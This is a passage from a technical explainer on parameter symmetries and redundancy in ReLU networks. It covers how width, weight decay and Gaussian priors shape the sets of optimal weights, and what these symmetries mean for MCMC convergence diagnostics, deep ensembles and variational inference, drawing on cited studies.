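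Hartmut Maennel, Olivier Bousquet and Sylvain Gelly described this effect for ReLU networks in 2018. They found that when the initial weights and learning rate are small, the weight vectors tend toward a limited number of directions. The training inputs determine these directions, regardless of the network's size.

Condensed neurons respond almost identically at every input, including inputs outside the training set. They are not exact copies, because in the idealized flow above the perpendicular part of w never reaches zero, so each neuron keeps a slightly different kink. The exact fiber may therefore contain only permutations and rescalings, although many directions around the weights are nearly flat. The simple equation stops applying once the network has fitted a large part of the targets, since the errors then depend on all the neurons together.

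### When extra width does not create near-copies

Near-copies need neurons that move a long way, and in some wide networks they hardly move. Consider

f(x) = (±σ(w₁·x) ± … ± σ(w_M·x)) / √M,

where the incoming weights start at ordinary size, not close to zero. About half the neurons are on at an input x of length 1. To raise the output there by 1, each active neuron has to move by only 2/√M, which is 0.2 at width 100 and 0.02 at width 10,000. A wider network can make the same change in its function with smaller individual movements, because more neurons contribute.

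This is *lazy training*, in which the neurons keep nearly the random directions they started with and training mainly adjusts how their outputs combine. Their lengths barely grow, so the turning described in the table stays small. The layer may still have many approximate linear relations, as any wide random layer does, but training does not add clusters of near-copies.

The initial scale of the weights therefore determines whether width leads to duplication. In 2021 Tao Luo, Zhi-Qin John Xu and colleagues mapped this dependence for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks in the limit of infinite width. In one regime, the incoming weights hardly change relative to their starting values. In another, the relative change grows without bound, and in experiments the active neurons condensed onto a few directions.

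Bayesian neural networks have a counterpart to lazy training. *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior* (2022) shows that, after a suitable change of coordinates, the posterior over the weights approaches the Gaussian prior as the width increases. For one hidden layer and Gaussian noise, a formula that Kobialka and colleagues use for a two-neuron example shows why. After averaging over the outgoing weights, the likelihood depends on the incoming weights only through the products of each neuron's activations at pairs of training inputs, summed over the neurons. If the prior variance of each outgoing weight is proportional to 1/M, where M is the number of neurons, this sum becomes an average. In a very wide layer, the average is nearly the same for almost any random draw of incoming weights, so the data barely shift the posterior toward neurons that line up.

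That result and Rügamer's experiment, in which surplus neurons did line up with the true ones, seem to conflict because they cover different settings. Rügamer's theory keeps the width constant while the amount of data grows, and the largest dataset had about 400 examples per neuron even at width 40. The result for very wide networks lets the width grow instead. When there are many examples per neuron, the data can determine where the visible kinks lie, and surplus neurons have to fit around them. Random neurons can already fit the data in countless ways when they far outnumber the examples.

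### Reconciling the measurements

Width has different effects because the studies count different kinds of redundancy at different kinds of weights:

| What counts as redundancy | At which weights | Effect of greater width |
|---|---|---|
| an exact hidden symmetry on all inputs | random, two hidden layers | rarer with a wider first layer, more common with a wider second layer |
| an exact linear relation on the training inputs | any | certain once neurons outnumber training inputs |
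| an approximate linear relation | random or trained | more common, even without training |
| near-copies of a neuron | trained from small weights, or sampled with many examples per neuron | more neurons per direction if the number of directions stays limited |
| near-copies of a neuron | after lazy training | little or no increase due to training |

These statements can all hold for the same network. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons has condensed during training on 721 examples. Its activation matrix must have exact linear relations between neurons, because there are more neurons than examples. Many neurons are near-copies, so outgoing weight can move between them with little effect on the output for any input. But if all the kinks still differ slightly, the network may have no exact hidden symmetry.

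Testing on new inputs can distinguish near-copies from relations that depend on the training data. The relation σ(x + 1) = 2σ(x) − σ(x − 1) holds for inputs of 1 or more but can fail below 1. Near-copies such as σ(x) and σ(x − 0.01) stay close on all inputs. A researcher could find the flattest reweightings on the training inputs, then measure how much they change the outputs on held-out inputs. Repeating the measurement at the initial weights would show how much of the remaining redundancy existed before training.

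Bona-Pellissier and colleagues measured ranks on handwritten digits that allow a partial comparison of this kind. Above width 25, the rank of J was lower on the training images than on the test images, so some directions were flat only on the training images. From width 65 on, the 6,000 training images also provide too few rows for J to reach its maximum rank, so both training and the shortage of data contribute to the gap.

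## What do weight decay and Gaussian priors leave of the flat directions?

Weight decay penalizes rescaling a neuron but not dividing it among copies. Many flat directions therefore remain in a wide network, although they now lie in a bounded region.

*Weight decay*, or an L2 penalty, means training on the penalized loss

L(θ) + λ|θ|²,

where |θ|² is the sum of all squared weights, here called the cost of the weights. Suppose L is minus the log-likelihood, and the prior makes the weights independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance τ². Minus the log-posterior is then the penalized loss with λ = 1/(2τ²), up to a constant. The weights with the lowest penalized loss are those with the highest posterior density.

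### Balanced weights cost least

For a neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives

w² + a² ≥ 2|aw|,

with equality only if |w| = |a|. Rescaling keeps the product fixed, so each rescaling curve has a single cheapest point. On the curve aw = 6 it is (√6, √6), which costs 12, while (1, 6) costs 37. With a standard Gaussian prior (τ = 1), the prior density at (1, 6) is about 270,000 times lower than at the balanced point.

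The same holds for vectors of weights. *PathProx* (2022) proves that at a global minimum of the penalized loss, the incoming and outgoing weights of every ReLU neuron have equal norms, even in deep networks. If the two layers have different penalties λ₁ and λ₂, Kobialka and colleagues show that the penalty is smallest when the ratio of their norms is √(λ₂/λ₁).

*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a three-layer example with two training points, (½, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1/10) with target −1. The minimum-norm exact fit uses two separate chains of neurons, one that multiplies its input by 2 and one that multiplies its input by −10. Each weight in the first chain is the cube root of 2. Each weight in the second is the cube root of 10, except that the last is negative. The squared weights add up to about 6.2 in every layer.

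Once the norms balance, the penalty equals 2(|a₁||w₁| + … + |a_M||w_M|), as *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) points out. Neurons that cancel each other therefore increase the penalty. For example, computing 6σ(x) as 10σ(x) − 4σ(x) raises the minimum penalty from 12 to 2(10 + 4) = 28.

Training may take a long time to reach balance. Under gradient flow on the penalized loss, the difference D = |w|² − |a|², which is conserved without a penalty, decays at the rate 4λ. With λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.01, D takes about 170,000 steps to halve. A larger λ speeds this up but worsens the fit. *Minnorm training* (2018) shows both effects in a toy model. A strong penalty quickly led to weights that no longer fitted exactly, while with a penalty ten times weaker, the weights were still moving slowly toward the minimum-norm fit after 20,000 epochs.

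### From a surface to an arc

The two-neuron solutions for 6σ(x) with positive incoming weights form the three-dimensional surface w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ = 6. If the first neuron supplies a share s of the slope, the cheapest weights cost 2|s| + 2|6 − s|. This is 12 for every s between 0 and 6, and more for any other s. Balance then requires a₁ = w₁ and a₂ = w₂, which leaves

w₁² + w₂² = 6, with w₁ and w₂ at least 0.

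The surface has shrunk to a quarter circle. At one end, (√6, √6, 0, 0), the first neuron produces the entire output, and at the other, (0, 0, √6, √6), the second neuron does. The solutions in which the second neuron contributes nothing to the output shrink to the first end point, because such a neuron adds to the penalty unless all its weights are zero.

For any positive λ, the best slope is slightly below 6. With training inputs 1 and 2, noise variance 1 and a standard Gaussian prior, the best slope is 5.8, so the optima form the arc w₁² + w₂² = 5.8. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves that, for one-hidden-layer networks, minimizers of the penalized loss can accumulate only at the smallest-norm weights among those that fit best as the penalty goes to zero.

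Moving along the arc is a case of the √ρ split, which replaces a neuron (w, a) with k copies (√ρ_m w, √ρ_m a), where the shares ρ₁, …, ρ_k are nonnegative and add up to 1. The split preserves the function and the total weight decay penalty. If M neurons are copies of M* originals, M − M* shares can vary freely, so each extra neuron adds one flat dimension, regardless of how many inputs the network has.

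Kobialka and colleagues call the resulting set the *minimum-norm manifold*. Their formal definition is too broad because it includes all weights whose penalized loss equals that of the exact fit with the smallest penalty. In the example above, it would also admit a slope of 5.6, which fits worse but has a smaller penalty. Their proofs use only the split solutions.

Splitting also preserves the inner products between the hidden layer's activations at different inputs, which researchers use to compare representations. For positive inputs x and x′, the inner product is (w₁² + w₂²)xx′ = 6xx′ everywhere on the arc, but other rescalings would change it. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that, under a linear-independence condition, choosing the least norm determines these inner products uniquely at every width, and that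 they need not be unique when the condition fails.

### How large each copy's share is

The likelihood and the prior are constant on the minimum-norm manifold. Kobialka and colleagues conclude that the posterior restricted to this manifold is uniform, so equal lengths of the arc are equally probable. If θ is the angle along the arc, the first copy's share is ρ = cos²θ. A uniform angle makes shares near 0 or 1 more probable than shares near 1/2, because cos²θ changes slowly near the ends of the arc.

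For k copies, the shares follow a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over nonnegative numbers that sum to 1, with all parameters equal to ½. Squaring k independent standard Gaussian numbers and dividing each square by the sum of the squares gives a draw from this distribution. The result assumes a fixed assignment of copies to originals. It also assumes that the original network fits the data exactly, that no exact fit has a smaller weight decay penalty, and that the network has identifiable weights and linearly independent activation columns.

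The manifold has no volume, so its posterior probability is zero, and conditioning on it only makes sense as a limit. Kobialka and colleagues use a *tube*, the set of all weights within a distance ε of the manifold, and let ε go to zero. A neuron with p inputs, one output and no bias has p + 1 weights, so its weight vector can deviate in p perpendicular directions. They argue that the room in these directions grows as the pth power of the copy's norm, and hence as ρ^(p/2). Multiplying the previous density by this factor gives a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (p + 1)/2. For two copies, the laws differ considerably:

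| Distribution of the shares | Standard deviation | Chance that one copy holds over 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet(½), on the manifold | 0.35 | 41% |
| Dirichlet(1), tube with one input | 0.29 | 20% |
| Dirichlet(3), tube with five inputs | 0.19 | 2% |

The tube law also assumes that the manifold is smooth, with a unique nearest point for every point in the tube, and that the tube's cross-section does not depend on the shares. The second assumption contradicts the argument, in which the cross-section grows with the shares. A thin tube of constant radius has nearly the same cross-section everywhere, so it gives Dirichlet(½) again. To get (p + 1)/2, the tube has to allow every copy the same deviation in angle, so that a copy with half the norm can move only half as far.

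Rügamer's samples nevertheless support the larger parameter, which equals 3 with five inputs and gives the Beta(3, 3(k − 1)) shares that he measured. However, under a Gaussian prior on k neurons with p + 1 weights each, each neuron's share of the total squared norm follows the same distribution before any data are seen. The match may therefore reflect the prior more than the geometry near the manifold.

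### Typical weights are far from the cheapest ones

If the number of copies grows in proportion to M, the tube law implies that the average weight near the manifold shrinks like M^(−1/2) and the covariance between weights of different copies shrinks like M^(−2). Kobialka and colleagues assume here that the tube law has a limit, but do not verify this for particular ReLU networks. If 100 equal copies represented 6σ(x), each would have w = a ≈ 0.24.

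Samples from the posterior of a wide network need not look like this. A network with one input and 100 neurons has 200 weights, so under a standard Gaussian prior their squares add up to about 200. Fitting 6σ(x) barely changes that total, because about 50 neurons are active for positive inputs and the sum of their random products aw has a standard deviation of about 7, so a slope of 6 is not unusual. At every point on the manifold, the squared weights add up to only 12. The posterior density is highest there, but there is so little volume nearby that few samples land close to it. Kobialka and colleagues state that their conclusions require substantial posterior mass near the manifold. A much tighter prior would bring the samples closer.

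They also analyze a linear network, without ReLU, in which the M products w_m a_m must add up to a given slope. Each weight has mean zero, and its variance approaches the prior variance as M grows. The covariance between the two weights of a neuron is the slope divided by M, so with a slope of 6 and M = 100 it is only 0.06. Each weight on its own is therefore distributed almost as it would be without data, although the 100 covariances still add up to the slope of 6.

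### Prior conformity

Kobialka and colleagues call this resemblance between the posterior and the prior *prior conformity*. They explain it with a *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior near a reference point with a Gaussian. The Gauss-Newton version computes the curvature as if the outputs were linear in the weights. For Gaussian noise of variance s², the curvature matrix is

H = JᵀJ/s² + 2λI,

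where I is the identity matrix. If v is in the kernel of J, then Jv = 0 and Hv = 2λv. The variance along v is the inverse of the curvature, 1/(2λ) = τ², which is the prior variance. In the network with 1,001 weights and 721 training rows, at least 280 directions keep it.

The mean also agrees with the prior if the reference point is an optimum of the penalized loss. At an optimum, the gradient of L cancels 2λθ. This gradient is a linear combination of the rows of J, so θ is too, and it therefore has no component in the kernel of J.

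The approximation leaves out the curvature of the outputs, however, and on the arc this changes the answer. For two active copies, the exact second derivatives of the penalized loss at an optimum give:

| Direction in the kernel of J | Gauss-Newton variance | Variance from the exact curvature |
|---|---|---|
| along the arc | τ² | infinite |
| rescaling one copy | τ² | τ²/2 |

The penalized loss is constant along the arc, so its exact curvature there is zero. Along a rescaling curve, the penalty rises twice as fast as along a straight line because the curve bends away from the origin. Reducing the noise does not remove the discrepancy, because the remaining error at the optimum is proportional to s² and the omitted term divides that error by s².

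Neither Gaussian describes the arc itself, which ends after a length of about 5.4. A straight step of length t along its tangent raises the slope from 6 to 6 + t²/2, so with τ = 1, a step of one prior standard deviation raises it to 6.5. With 500 positive training inputs whose squares average 1 and a noise variance of 1, this step lowers the log-likelihood by about 62. The Gauss-Newton Gaussian therefore puts much of its probability on weights that fit badly. Kernel directions do have the prior variance for small enough steps, but single weights in wide networks resemble the prior because of the averaging over many neurons seen in the linear example.

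### Balance between layers

A more robust result of Kobialka and colleagues, the *layer-balance theorem*, covers ReLU networks of any depth without biases. It needs neither copies nor a manifold, only standard regularity conditions. Let W_l be the weights of layer l, d_l their number and τ_l² their prior variance. Under the posterior, the average squared norms of neighboring layers satisfy

E|W_l|²/τ_l² − E|W_{l+1}|²/τ_{l+1}² = d_l − d_{l+1}.

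The proof combines two identities. The first comes from rescaling: the inner product of a layer's weights with their gradient of L is the same for every layer. The second, Stein's identity, is a form of integration by parts. It shows that the inner product of W_l with the gradient of minus the log-posterior averages exactly d_l. That gradient is the gradient of L plus W_l/τ_l², so

E|W_l|²/τ_l² = d_l − c,

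where c is the average of the inner product that all layers share. Subtracting two neighboring layers gives the theorem.

A network with 8 inputs, three hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output has 128, 256, 256 and 16 weights in its successive layers. The output layer's average squared norm cannot be negative, so c is at most 16. The average squared weight in the two middle layers is therefore at least 1 − 16/256, or 94%, of the prior variance. If c were 12, the average squared weight would be 95% of the prior variance in the middle layers but only 25% in the output layer.

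This fits what Kobialka and colleagues saw in samples from networks with four hidden layers. The distributions of weights in the middle layers were close to the prior, while those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were tightly concentrated. The theorem restricts only average squares, so it does not explain the shapes of these distributions.

With equal penalties, all layers have the same norm at the optimum, but the posterior averages of their squared norms are larger for layers with more weights.

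### What biases change

Rescaling a neuron also multiplies its bias, so if the penalty includes biases, balance means |w|² + b² = |a|². Ordinary training often leaves biases out of the penalty, in which case balance means |w| = |a|.

Penalizing biases changes which functions have a small penalty. Consider a neuron with one input whose kink is at t and changes the slope by s. When its incoming and outgoing weights are balanced, its penalty is 2|s|√(1 + t²) if the bias is penalized and 2|s| if it isn't, so the penalty grows with the kink's distance from the origin only in the first case. For example, the function x can be written as σ(x − t) − σ(t − x) + t for any t. Changing t leaves the penalty unchanged if biases are unpenalized, but if they are penalized, the penalty is smallest at t = 0. Moving a hidden kink in a deep network also changes only biases, so it leaves the penalty unchanged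 unless the penalty includes them.

Kobialka and colleagues attribute the different patterns in the first and last layers to biases, which shift the inputs and add a constant to the output. They compared a Gaussian prior on the biases with a uniform one and found wider distributions under the uniform prior but similar shapes near the peak. A uniform prior over all real numbers would give the posterior infinite total mass, because once a first-layer neuron's bias is negative enough, the neuron is off at every training input and all lower values fit equally well.

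### The set of optima at different widths

*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, 2026) compares the optima with and without a penalty for a network with one input, no biases and training inputs on both sides of zero. Without a penalty, the 2m weights of m neurons must satisfy two equations, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, so for large m the optima form an unbounded set of dimension 2m − 2. The penalty makes the set bounded and removes one dimension per neuron, leaving m − 2, which still grows with width.

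Apart from special cases at small widths, the penalty does not change how the set of optima is connected. At width 2, one neuron fits each side, and the two possible orderings of the neurons are disconnected from each other. From width 3 on, the optima form one connected set. At width 3 with a penalty, this set is a ring of six arcs. At each corner, one neuron has zero weights, and along each arc, two neurons jointly fit one side.

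A strong penalty can also eliminate every useful solution. Eshima and Yamada divide the network's output by a factor α that grows with width. If the penalty coefficient shrinks more slowly than 1/α, the only optimum at large widths has all weights equal to zero. On a yacht dataset, networks trained with SGD collapsed to zero, but networks trained with AdamW did not. AdamW uses *decoupled* weight decay, which shrinks the weights separately from its adaptive gradient step. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), most large modern networks are trained with decoupled weight decay, which breaks the correspondence with a Gaussian prior. Decoupling cannot fully explain why AdamW avoided the collapse, because Adam with an ordinary L2 penalty avoided it too. Adam had the same objective as SGD but did not reach the global minimum in a million epochs. Results about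 penalized optima may therefore have little bearing on networks trained with Adam or AdamW.

*Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) describes how the optima of a penalized one-hidden-layer network change with width, for any number of inputs. It builds on *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023), which describes the optima using a convex version of the training problem that Pilanci and Ergen introduced in 2020. The idea is to group neurons by their activation pattern on the training inputs and the sign of their outgoing weight. If two neurons in a group are not parallel, merging them gives the same training outputs with a lower penalty, so at an optimum all neurons in a group must point in the same direction.

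For a strictly convex loss such as squared error, all optima give the same training outputs. Each optimum then assigns nonnegative sizes to a finite set of fixed directions so that their contributions add up to those outputs. The possible sizes form a polytope, and the hidden width limits how many of them can be nonzero.

Let m* be the smallest number of neurons in any optimum, and M* the largest number in an optimum whose activation columns are linearly independent. With n training inputs, Kim and colleagues prove:

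| Hidden width | Set of optima |
|---|---|
| m* | finitely many isolated points |
| m* + 1 or more | continuous paths join some optima |
| M* | at least one isolated point, so not connected |
| M* + 1 or more | no isolated points; paths join all orderings of an optimum |
| the smaller of m* + M* and n + 1, or more | one connected set |

Reordering again uses a spare neuron, but now all its weights are zero. It can take over any other neuron directly, as its share of that neuron's contribution rises from 0 to 1, so three moves swap two neurons. At width n + 1 and above, the sublevel sets of the penalized loss are connected too. Nguyen's argument for the unpenalized loss does not apply here, because it gives idle neurons arbitrary incoming weights, which now add to the penalty.

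The paths in the table can change the network's function. Kim and colleagues take training inputs −√3 and √3, both with target 1, penalized biases and no output bias. With their penalty, every optimum outputs 0.95 at both inputs. One neuron can do this with a constant function, and two neurons can do it with the same penalty using a function that dips to 0.475 between the inputs. At width 2, no continuous path of optima connects the dipping function to the constant one, whose neuron can split into copies. At width 3, a continuous family of optima with different functions connects them.

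This tie depends on the exact inputs. If they move out to −2 and 2, the valley has a strictly lower penalty, and if they move in to −1.5 and 1.5, the constant does. For every size n ≥ 2, Kim and colleagues construct infinitely many datasets, each with infinitely many exact fits that tie for the lowest penalty. On one such dataset of five points, gradient descent on a ten-neuron network found several of the tied functions, although some runs got stuck in local minima. These functions agree on the training inputs but differ more and more as x grows.

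Etienne Boursier and Nicolas Flammarion proved in 2023 that only one function fits the data exactly with the smallest penalty if there is one input, the penalty includes biases, and the network has an additional unpenalized linear term. Kim and colleagues show that dropping the linear term, or adding a second input, can make the solution non-unique. They conjecture that the datasets for which this happens have measure zero. If so, for almost all datasets the only continuous freedom left at the optimum of a one-hidden-layer network is in how neurons are split into copies.

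## What does non-identifiability do to Bayesian inference?

Bayesian inference makes predictions by averaging over the posterior:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | data) dθ

Equivalent weights make the same predictions, so an algorithm doesn't need to visit all of them, as long as it gives each function the correct total probability. Non-identifiability makes the posterior over weights far more complicated but doesn't change the average over functions. Whether it harms inference depends on how the algorithm approximates that average.

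### Why weights are a poor test of convergence

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods approximate the average with a *chain*, a random walk through weight space that in the long run spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. To check whether a run has been long enough, researchers usually start several chains at different points and compare them. The standard statistic, R-hat, compares variation between chains with variation within them, and is close to 1 when the chains agree.

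R-hat can be badly misleading when computed for weights. For example, a two-neuron network with both incoming weights fixed at 1, to rule out rescaling, can represent 2σ(x) + 3σ(x − 1) with biases (0, −1) or, if the neurons are swapped, (−1, 0). Suppose one chain samples around each solution. If b₁ has a standard deviation of 0.05 within each chain, its R-hat is about 14, and values above 1.1 usually count as a failure to converge. But the two chains sample the same functions, so R-hat for the prediction at any input is close to 1. Waiting for the chains to move between the solutions could take a very long time, because the weights in between fit badly, and it would not improve the predictions.

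Checking chains weight by weight can also lead to the opposite error, of missing a real failure to converge. In the linear network with 100 neurons from the previous section, a slope of 6 gives the two weights of each neuron a covariance of only 0.06. A chain stuck near slope 6 and a chain stuck near slope 0 would have almost the same distribution for every individual weight.

Both examples are reasons to compare the chains' predictions rather than their weights. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues also recommend this in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023). They cite large experiments by Pavel Izmailov and colleagues in which the chains' predictions mixed better than their weights. The comparison should include inputs unlike the training data, because two functions can agree on the training data and differ elsewhere, as 6σ(x) and 6x do when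 every training input is positive. Even then, the comparison cannot reveal a function that all the chains have missed.

### One copy of each function is enough

Wiese and colleagues work out the consequences for networks with finitely many symmetries, such as tanh networks. If the prior is the same for equivalent weights, the weight space divides into equal copies, and averaging predictions over one copy gives the same result as averaging over all of them. A tanh network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons has at least (16! × 2¹⁶)³ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁵⁴ copies, but its predictions stabilized within 1,274 samples, each from a separate chain.

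The argument also covers permutations of ReLU neurons. Wiese and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning works for rescaling, but a Gaussian prior varies along a rescaling curve, so a function's share of the probability depends on the whole curve. If the slope is the product aw of two standard Gaussian weights, raising it from 1 to 6 lowers the prior density at the balanced point 148-fold, but lowers the total along the curve 338-fold. A sampler that kept only the balanced point of each curve would have to correct for this difference.

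Chains can also find functions that really differ. Wiese and colleagues give a formula for the number of chains needed to find them all. In their example, a new chain reaches one of three groups of functions, with probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%, and the formula gives 1,274 chains for a 99% chance of finding all three. This is very cautious, because the chance that 56 chains all miss the rarest group is already below 1% (0.92⁵⁶).

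A harder problem is that a chain's chance of reaching a group may not equal the group's posterior probability. Wiese and colleagues take one sample from each chain and weight all samples equally. Unless the chains move between groups, this gives too much weight to groups that are easy to reach.

They tested the method on nine datasets with two tanh networks. They measured performance by the *log pointwise predictive density* (LPPD), the logarithm of the density that the averaged prediction assigns to the true output, averaged over test examples. Higher is better. Many short chains did at least as well as one long chain in 16 of 18 cases, though the difference was often small. On the concrete data, the smaller network scored −0.41 with many chains and −0.44 with one. The largest difference was on a yacht dataset, where the larger network scored 3.31 with many chains and 0.15 with one.

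Wiese and colleagues cite earlier findings that symmetries slow sampling because a chain wastes time on equivalent weights. But they call equivalent weights "a benign phenomenon", since no chain has to visit all of them.

### Removing the symmetries

In 2017 Arya Pourzanjani and colleagues suggested sorting the neurons by bias, so that b₁ < b₂ < … < b_M, which leaves only one of the M! possible orders. Exact inference would give the same predictions with or without this rule, so any benefit has to come from easier sampling or approximation. The rule also works poorly when biases are close together. For |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x), both biases are near zero, so tiny fluctuations decide which neuron comes first, and both orders remain after sorting.

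Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, sort the neurons and scale each one to unit length. They write the posterior as a mixture in which all permutations are equally probable but rescalings are not. For a digit classifier with 392 parameters, they computed the rescaling with the lowest weight-decay penalty. None of the networks they had trained with weight decay had reached it, which is consistent with weight decay balancing the weights slowly.

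They then used 1,000 independently trained networks as a stand-in for the true posterior and measured how far various approximations were from it. Methods that combined several training runs came closer than methods built around one. *Deep ensembles*, which average the predictions of independently trained networks, scored best. This result follows from the choice of reference, which also consists of independently trained networks.

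In a second experiment, more directly relevant to symmetry, Laurent and colleagues compared the predictions of 1,000 image classifiers in pairs and found no sign that any two had learned nearly the same function. Independent training runs of a large network therefore seem to produce few permuted copies, which limits the benefit of removing them.

### Do wider networks have simpler posteriors?

Kobialka and colleagues argue that redundancy can make sampling easier. They drew up to 10,000 chains of 1,000 samples each from a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, starting each chain from weights fitted by ordinary training. They also sampled a network with only three hidden neurons. Both networks predicted the noise of wing sections from the same data. In the small network, the distributions of single weights and pairs of weights had several separate peaks. In the large network, these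 distributions were smooth and often resembled the prior, an effect they call prior conformity.

Permutation alone can produce this smoothness, which they take as a sign that the posterior is connected. Suppose 100 neurons have kinks evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and every chain is stuck in its own random order. Across many chains, the first neuron's kink takes all 100 positions about equally often, so its distribution looks smooth even though no chain can reach another's order. With three neurons, the distribution would have three separate peaks.

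Width may also help samplers by making it less likely that every neuron is off, which leaves the likelihood with no direction for the sampler to follow. If a network has one positive input and its incoming weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, all M neurons are off with probability 2^(−M), which is 12.5% for three neurons and about 0.0015% for 16.

Kobialka and colleagues also measured how LPPD improved as they added chains. Most of the gain came from the first 10 to 20, with slow further improvement up to 10,000. This suggests that a modest number of chains can give useful predictions. It is weaker evidence that 20 chains cover the posterior, because an average over independent chains levels off even if they miss parts of it. If the density that one chain assigns to a test output has a small relative variance v, the logarithm of the average over K chains falls short of its limit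 by about v/(2K). Ten chains therefore remove 90% of a single chain's shortfall and 20 remove 95%, whatever the posterior looks like. A group of functions that one chain in a hundred reaches would be missing from 20 chains 82% of the time.

### Comparisons with cheaper methods

Kobialka and colleagues used networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons to compare MCMC with an ensemble of ten trained networks, a Laplace approximation for the last layer, and mean-field variational inference, which treats all weights as independent Gaussians. The table gives the typical prediction error, with LPPD in parentheses.

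| Dataset | Laplace | Mean-field | Deep ensemble | MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.237 (−1.06) | 0.276 (−0.98) | 0.269 (−0.29) | 0.184 (0.02) |
| Bike sharing | 0.252 (−1.05) | 0.318 (−0.99) | 0.253 (−0.22) | 0.262 (−0.06) |
| Concrete | 0.482 (−1.13) | 0.350 (−1.00) | 0.297 (−0.51) | 0.270 (0.04) |
| Energy | 0.065 (−1.05) | 0.126 (−0.95) | 0.050 (1.56) | 0.041 (1.95) |

MCMC had the best LPPD on every dataset and the smallest error on all but bike sharing. However, the LPPD gaps to the Laplace and mean-field methods are hard to interpret. On the energy data, the Laplace predictions were off by about 0.065, and a Gaussian with that standard deviation would score about 1.3. The actual score was −1.05, so the predicted spread was badly wrong. The noise setting could have caused this as easily as the approximation of the posterior.

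On these small networks, running one chain took 8 to 12 times as long as training one ensemble member. Sampling still predicted better when both methods had about the same computing time. On the airfoil data, 10 chains reached an LPPD of 0.77, while 125 trained networks reached 0.03. On a radar dataset, a single chain did better than 8,000 trained networks (−0.15 against −0.29). One chain usually stays near its starting point, so much of the benefit seems to come from sampling around a solution, which an ensemble doesn't do, and less from finding additional solutions.

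The advantage was smaller for image classification. With a network of 76,106 parameters on CIFAR-10, ten chains reached 82.7% accuracy and an LPPD of −0.515, while ten trained networks reached 82.2% and −0.534. Here sampling took only about 25% more time, partly because Kobialka and colleagues used a sampler that needs less computation and works with small batches of data.

None of these results isolates the effect of non-identifiability. The sampler differs between datasets, and the small and large networks differ in depth as well as width. The prior over outputs also changes, even when every weight keeps a standard Gaussian prior. In a network with three hidden layers of width M and no biases, the prior variance of each output is (M/2)³ times the squared length of the input, which is a factor of 512 at width 16 and 4,096 at width 32. A cleaner experiment would vary only the width, shrink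 the prior variances of the weights to keep the outputs on the same scale, and run the same sampler for the same time.

### Variational fits that land between copies

*Variational inference* replaces sampling with optimization. It chooses a simple distribution q over the weights that maximizes

(average log-likelihood under q) − KL(q, prior).

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from the prior. In the mean-field version, q has a single peak, while the posterior has a peak for every ordering of the neurons.

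A single peak would do no harm if it lay on one of the copies, but Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) show in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* that it may lie between them. They fitted one Gaussian to an equal mixture of two standard Gaussians. The fit centered on one of the two when their centers were more than about 5 standard deviations apart, but when they were closer, it lay in the middle and was too wide.

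The midpoint between two equivalent weight settings can fit badly. For example, a network of the form σ(w₁x) + σ(w₂x) can represent α|x| with weights (α, −α) or (−α, α). Their midpoint is (0, 0), where the output is always zero. Gelberg and colleagues observed this kind of interpolation for small α. They also prove that in wide one-hidden-layer networks, every weight vector has a permuted copy whose distance from it is small relative to the vector's length, so they expect the problem to get worse with width.

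Their remedy is to average q over all permutations. This does not change the functions that q represents, so it matters only during training, where it adds a term to the objective that measures how much a sample of the weights reveals about which permutation it came from. The term rewards moving the permuted copies of q apart if they overlap, but if they don't, it equals log M!, a constant that doesn't affect training.

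The measured benefit was small. For α = 0.2, the average squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.12, but it varied between runs by more than that difference. On handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 95.43% to 95.55% at width 30 and hardly changed at width 5. The method may improve results more with a better estimate of the extra term, which is currently based on at most 19 random permutations. At width 30 there are 30! ≈ 2.7 × 10³² permutations, so a random sample will almost never include one that only swaps two similar neurons, where overlap is most likely. Gelberg and colleagues suggest drawing nearby permutations more often.

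### Variational fits that switch neurons off

Mean-field inference can also use redundancy to improve the value of its objective. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted a network with 50 tanh neurons to Boston house prices. After fitting, 39 of the neurons had outgoing weights tightly concentrated at zero and incoming weights that had returned to the prior.

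The reason is the KL term. Under a standard Gaussian prior, a weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 1.8 to this term, and a weight that keeps the prior distribution adds nothing. The housing data have 13 features, so each neuron has 15 weights: 13 incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight. If an active neuron needs a standard deviation of 0.1 for all of them, it adds at least 27. A neuron that is switched off needs only a precise outgoing weight, so it adds 1.8.

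Exact inference would assign less probability to outgoing weights near zero than approximate inference does, especially with little data. Trippe and Turner generated data from a 50-neuron network and started the fit at the true weights, but the fit still switched off many neurons. The effect was weaker with 100 examples than with 5.

More flexible approximations often did worse. On the yacht data, the test log-likelihood was −0.70 when all weights had the same fixed variance, −1.00 when mean-field inference fitted the variances, and −2.26 when the weights within each layer could also be correlated. Fixed variances prevent a neuron from switching off in this way. The method with correlated weights also lacked a technique that makes training less noisy, so flexibility may not be the only reason for its poor result.

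### Wide variational fits that ignore the data

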